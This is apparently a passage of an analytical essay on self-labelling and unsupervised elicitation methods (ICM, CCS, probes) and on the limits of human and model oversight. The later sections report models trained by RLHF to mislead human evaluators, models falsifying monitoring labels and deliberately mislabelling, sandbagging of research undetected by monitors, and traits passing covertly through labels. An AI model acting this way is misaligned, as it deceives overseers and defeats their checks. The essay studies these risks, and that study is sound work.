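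A gold answer or a news article about the company would break the tie. For Arnel's problem, a program that checks the arithmetic against the original question would be enough. Even a rule written by a person can supply information, as the consistency rule for TruthfulQA did by specifying which answers had to share a label.

Qiu and colleagues answer this objection by noting that most false but coherent sets of answers would conflict with something in the pretraining data, which makes them improbable from the start. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right set. Wei and colleagues prove that even when unlabelled examples fall into perfectly clear classes, a model can recover the classes but not their names. It could separate every true statement from every false one and still have the two labels swapped.

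## When the model settles on the wrong concept

A model may also divide the examples cleanly by the wrong concept, because the most salient concept (the distinction the model draws most readily) may not be the one the developer intended.

Wen and colleagues built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem per pair mentioned the sun, and the gold labels always marked that poem as better. They described the task only as choosing the better poem. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing. A person with the same instructions couldn't have guessed the rule either, so the test shows a limit of working without labels rather than a flaw in ICM's search.

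The wrong concept is harder to spot when it seems to fit the task. In a comment on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, a reader described running the method on everyday moral dilemmas and regularly asking the model to explain its labels. By the middle of the run, the explanations described one group as restraint and self-care and the other as assertiveness and risk-taking for a moral end. A developer who wanted to know which choices were right would have got labels for something closer to temperament. This is only an anecdote, and a model's explanation of its labels may be wrong.

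### Searching for truth in a model's activations

Researchers had met this problem before ICM. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. The developer writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
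2. The model processes both versions, and the developer records the activations.
3. The developer subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". This removes the most obvious difference, which is the last word.
4. The developer trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability of being true.

Training the probe needs no labels. For each question, it minimizes

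loss = [P(Yes version) − (1 − P(No version))]² + [the smaller of the two probabilities]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second discourages hedging. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 for each gives 0.25. But 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" also gives 0.01, so the developer can't tell from the loss which answer is true. The researchers reported results for whichever direction was more accurate. Identifying that direction requires gold labels, though they also sketched a way to choose without any.

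Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. Putting questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly, although Burns, Ye and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

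The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could represent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt instead included a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The researchers note that these probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

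In a subtler version, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. The example prompts showed this habit, but she gave no opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer on company texts. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a developer would get one concept or the other by chance.

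A probe trained on gold labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. But the unsupervised methods often picked out something else. CCS also tended to agree with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most and doesn't take into account whether answers are consistent. The logical conditions in CCS may therefore have mattered less than which feature was most prominent.

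Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses this problem, and ICM did beat CCS by a wide margin on three benchmarks. But Alice's opinions are mutually predictable too. Once a few labels match them, a model can predict the rest from the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs may be consistent. Llama, for example, can answer surveys as a typical Jordanian or Republican would.

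### Political leaning, toxicity and a professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. Each method scores how likely a statement is to be true.

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | Nothing beyond the task description |
| Prompt with random labels | Examples with arbitrary labels |
| Bootstrapping | The model's own earlier guesses |
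| CCS and PCA probes | Activations without labels |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Gold labels for simple comparisons of numbers |

They also tried random probes and combinations of these methods, and used prompts and probes with gold labels for the task itself as upper limits. They list as a limitation that they tested no methods that fine-tune the model. The model had to give its verdict without reasoning first. The results apply to ICM only indirectly, through bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute, and models that train on their own labels may behave differently.

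In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added a line reporting that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when the researchers changed its tense.

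The researchers suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the same losses it is meant to explain. A professor's answer is also normally good evidence, and the model was not told that this professor was right only half the time.

The next test used existing text with no added distraction. LIAR is a collection of political statements, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better. Salience may not fully explain this, since a small model can often recognize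 a statement's politics from its wording without knowing whether the statement is true.

Ignorance is less likely to explain the results on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The task was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, which a reader can usually tell from the text alone. For every method except bootstrapping, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. A clear task description was therefore not enough to make the model judge the requested concept.

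### Training sets with few examples of one class

A developer who wants to catch rare misconduct may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. This should be a particular problem for CCS because it subtracts averages from the activations. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If half of the proposed solutions are correct, the "Yes" versions average 0, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If all of them are correct, the "Yes" versions average +1 and the "No" versions average −1, so subtracting each average leaves 0 everywhere and removes the distinction CCS is meant to find.

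On GSM8K, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse when every training solution was correct. But when every training solution was incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising. The simple account of what the subtraction removes predicts failure in both cases, so it is evidently incomplete.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 70B, because it was trained only on number comparisons and the imbalance couldn't affect it. With Llama 8B it reached only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

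Performance was already poor with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary on Anthropic's blog, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length. A method might have scored well by detecting which model wrote the commands, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

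### Questions without a factual answer

Some questions have no answer that a model could know, and a good method should then give a score near the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as a claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. They used Llama 70B and measured how much of the variation in its scores came from within the arithmetic:

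relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on politics, and μ is the average of each set. If G has a variance of 4, P has a variance of 1, and their averages are equal, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If G and P have the same distribution, it is 50%.

Every method without gold labels for the task scored below 60%, even though some separated correct from incorrect arithmetic with an AUROC above 0.8. If the arithmetic and political scores had equal averages, 60% would mean the arithmetic scores were spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones. Bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer correct.

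Some of the other low scores arose because methods, including CCS, had learned to tell arithmetic from politics, which is a much easier distinction than truth. The last term in the formula grows when a method gives one subject higher scores than the other. In the example above, a gap of 4 between the averages would reduce relative confidence from 80% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture of subjects is unrealistic, and a set of factual questions of varying difficulty would have been a fairer test.

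### Adding easy labelled examples

People can often label easy examples reliably even when they can't judge hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on hard science, mathematics and trivia questions. Training or prompting with easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Easy examples can work better than hard ones when the hard ones have more labelling errors.

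Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Accuracy gains shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before fine-tuning. Each GSM8K level has only about 132 questions, so small differences on that benchmark could be due to chance, but the pattern was similar across models.

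The two papers also define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, but Kordi and colleagues found that most such measures barely correlate with difficulty for models. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for models, which could explain why training on them worked so well. The human measure is more relevant to a developer who relies on human labellers.

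Easy examples may also teach a narrower concept than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without "not". In some early layers, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they consistently called true ones false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophantic answers did not transfer to five other kinds of truth, although a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. This result favours using varied easy examples, but when Canavan and colleagues added more datasets to their number comparisons, early tests on GSM8K showed little change.

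They also hoped that easy labels and unsupervised methods would make up for each other's weaknesses. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. On the command sequences, this combination lost the advantage of easy labels, since only the probe that ignored the unbalanced training set scored above 0.75. The combined probe also still tracked political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments.

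### Combining many probes

If the most salient concept is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main PCA directions. One version adds each probe with a positive weight if it agrees with the probes already added on more than half of the examples, and with a negative weight otherwise. The other gives more weight to probes that do better on the easy labels, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

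The ensembles of PCA probes that avoided learning political leaning on LIAR failed on Civil Comments. In the test that mixed arithmetic with politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels was also worse than other methods at telling right arithmetic from wrong. Many of the PCA directions may partly reflect the same salient feature, in which case the probes share the errors it causes.

Two other adjustments didn't help much either. Rescaling the probes to give each equal influence made performance worse when the prompt included the professor's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's average to remove a distracting feature, but on the same task this barely improved the accuracy of CCS or PCA. For unbalanced training sets, the researchers suggest using the model's first guesses to select a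 more even mix of examples. They did not test this, and those guesses could also follow the wrong concept.

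## Overseeing models that know more than their annotators

In nearly all these experiments, researchers could tell when self-labels were wrong because they had gold labels to compare them with. Developers won't have gold labels for tasks that are too hard for people to judge. The case that Wen and colleagues make for relying on a model's own labels in such tasks has four premises:

1. People's judgments become less reliable as tasks get harder.
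2. A model that trains on those judgments learns to satisfy the judge, whether or not its answers are right.
3. A capable model already has the relevant knowledge from its original training.
4. A developer can draw that knowledge out without labels.

ICM's results support the claims about the model's knowledge, but only for subjects the model has already learned and concepts it readily recognizes. The claims about human judges need separate evidence.

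### Models that learn to convince people

The best-known test is an earlier paper with the same first author, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models on automatic rewards that stood in for human approval. People then judged answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

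| Task and reward | Human judgments that were wrong, before (%) | After (%) | Wrong answers that people approved, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, reward model for general chat | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories, and wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

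Even before training, the evaluators did only slightly better than chance on the stories. But the gold answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the task wasn't beyond human ability. These results show that hurried judgments are unreliable. This is a weaker claim than the first premise, but it still matters because many developers rely on such judgments.

The evidence that training made matters worse is weaker than the table suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the training setup cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right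 but could not check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and having a newer Llama model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. With the stories cut again, the newer model learned little but still didn't show that pattern. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

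This experiment mostly didn't create the case that worries people, in which a model knows the right answer and argues for a wrong one. A judge who can't see the story may resemble a person overseeing a model that knows more, but here the model usually couldn't find the answer either. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

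The second premise also applies to model judges. A model trained with the reward model that Gadetsky and colleagues built from self-labels eventually learned to write one-step solutions. Replacing a human judge with a model changes which of the judge's mistakes the trained model can exploit, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit them.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses self-labels to train a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The central difficulty is that nobody has gold labels for such cases, so the developer can't measure the detector's accuracy on them. Good results on GSM8K would offer little reassurance. If the detector has learned the wrong concept, the developer may find out only after it has missed something serious.

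An obvious precaution is to have people check a random sample of the model's labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong and people recognize every error they see, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1% of a model's labels are wrong, checking 299 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the model produced ten thousand labels or ten million.

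But people may not recognize the errors. If they catch only a share s of those they see, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − e × s)ⁿ

In the story task with the general reward model, people approved about 70% of wrong answers after training, so s, the share of wrong answers they caught, was about 30%. If 1% of answers are wrong, 299 checks then have a 59% chance of catching at least one error. Reaching 95% takes about 1,000 checks, and no number is enough if s is zero.

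False alarms add to the problem. If the same people also reject a quarter of the correct labels, then in a sample of 299 with three errors, they would flag about 74 correct labels and one wrong one. Someone would then need a better way to tell which was which, and a developer who had one would have done better to use it from the start.

Finding rare errors requires far larger samples. If an error occurs once in 10,000 labels, even perfect checkers must check about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing it. Such an error could still be the most important one, for example if a fraud detector misses only the most skilful attempts.

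A developer could estimate s by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the checkers find, but planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a type of probe that had separated good from bad programs almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) when a model had been deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than chance on the errors that arose in their own training runs. They also warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled like any other evaluator.

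### Judges that make the same mistakes

If people can't check the labels, another model might. This helps most when the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

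Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.36, which is the 6.7 points of extra agreement divided by the 18.7 points possible. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

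Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

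The judge may be unable to detect errors that it would make itself, as in most of the apparent self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues examined. It would then be less biased than it looks, but no more useful for catching those errors.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If this trend continues, a second model will become a weaker check on the first as people rely on it more. The finding is a correlation from multiple-choice tests, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier. A second model can still help, because it often avoids errors that the first repeats in every sample.

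Less accurate judges may also be worth keeping. In weak-to-strong experiments, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. They looked at test questions that the weak supervisor got right but that a copy of the student trained on gold labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly, so it had evidently learned something from the supervisor that the copy had not learned from gold labels. People's mistakes probably differ from a model's more than another model's do, so their labels may add something even when they are less accurate overall.

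### Traits that pass through labels

Labels can also carry traits unrelated to the task. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, from *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

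The effect also occurs with sentences, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, but did not significantly change their preference for owls.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same opening instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to its original 8.9%.

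Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also tested whether teacher and student must share a starting model. When they did, 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and half of these exceeded their controls by more than 35 points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figure was 19% and the typical increase was under one point. A shared starting model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the transfer much stronger.

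A judge model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge biased towards one animal chose between them. Training on these pairwise choices shifted the student's preference towards that animal, and a second round sometimes strengthened the effect. But the researchers chose the lists by comparing the judge's scores with and without the bias, which isolates the bias far more than ordinary judging would.

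In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward was the full score from a judge that shared the student's base model. They found clear transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text. The effects were small. The relative probability of two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between students with different judges, and the animals that students actually named changed in only two combinations. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in another model family or from larger models.

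They also made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, this had clearly shifted the student's preferences in six of twelve combinations, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two.

Self-labels come from a model with the same starting point as the student, which is the condition that most favours the transfer of traits. But a labeller that is an exact copy of the student has no new traits to pass on. I would worry more about a developer using a finished assistant to label data for a fresh copy of the assistant's base model. An unwanted trait in the assistant could then pass to the new model through labels that look accurate. So far, the evidence for this comes from small models and mostly concerns favourite animals.

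A model might also mislabel examples deliberately, which Canavan and colleagues do not test. A model with aims of its own could give whichever labels protected them. If it did so by a consistent rule, the labels would be easy to predict from one another, so they could be as coherent as honest ones. This is no longer entirely hypothetical. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies of models from several developers that Anthropic published in July 2026, includes one on models falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Corrupting their own training data would be a different act, but it would require a similar willingness to give false labels.

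### What people should keep doing

Even supporters of self-labels expect people to keep part of the work. The main proposals differ in what people contribute and in how that contribution can fail:

| People's task | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name the concept | The distinction the labels should follow | The model may judge a more salient one |
| Write principles | Guidance for cases with no single right answer | The model may interpret them differently from their authors |
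| Audit random samples | An estimate of the error rate | People may miss the errors |
| Label easy cases | Reliable examples of the right concept | The lesson may not carry over to hard cases |
| Build outside checks | Information that depends on neither people's nor the model's beliefs | Many tasks have nothing a program can check |

Wen and colleagues suggest combining several of these. People would write a constitution, the model would use ICM to label which replies follow it better, and people, perhaps with help from other models, would check that the model had understood the principles. This plan relies on the final check to protect the assistant from a misread principle, so it has the same weakness as any audit. The principles that most need checking may be the ones whose application people find hardest to judge.

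Outside checks are the most dependable where they exist. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

Tests for programs offer less protection because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. In a pilot study for the programming experiment, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had 34 per problem. Rewarding a model for passing the two easiest tests was close to rewarding it for satisfying a person, and the results were similar.

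Where no outside check exists, careful reviews should work better than many quick ones. Detecting a 1% error rate takes about 1,000 checks if reviewers catch 30% of the errors they see, but only 332 if they catch 90%. A careful review therefore replaces about three quick ones, and more if it also reduces false alarms. This assumes that extra time helps. It probably would have for the stories, since people without a time limit had supplied the gold answers, but it might not for a task that no expert can judge.

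Easy labelled cases can show which of two labels means "true", which a model can't work out from coherence alone. A developer can also hold some back as a test. Failing it would be a clear warning, but a model that passes may still apply a different concept to hard cases.

### Automating the research

Supporters of self-labels can point out that errors in human labels can go unnoticed too. On a task that people can't judge, the realistic alternative to a model's labels is poor human labels, whose errors would be just as hard for a developer to find. On the blog task, for example, the model was much more accurate than the annotators. People can still decide what the model should aim for while leaving it the judgments it makes better than they do.

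The methods may also improve quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Anthropic takes this as a sign that automating this kind of research is already practical.

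Sceptics can answer that we know the model was better on the blog task only because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Research on weak supervision likewise measures progress on tasks with known answers. Agents that try hundreds of methods may find one that does well on those tasks for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, and nobody could measure how much worse it does on a task without gold labels. The agents might also do the research badly on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), Anthropic found that models could sabotage machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. Its *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (June 2026) introduced a way to test defences against this kind of sabotage in alignment research.

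The disagreement depends largely on whether success on tasks people can check predicts success on tasks they can't. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the methods' intended use, such as misleading features and very rare examples of misconduct. Automated researchers could work on these harder datasets as readily as on easy ones, but people would still have to judge how closely the datasets resemble tasks for which nobody has the answers.
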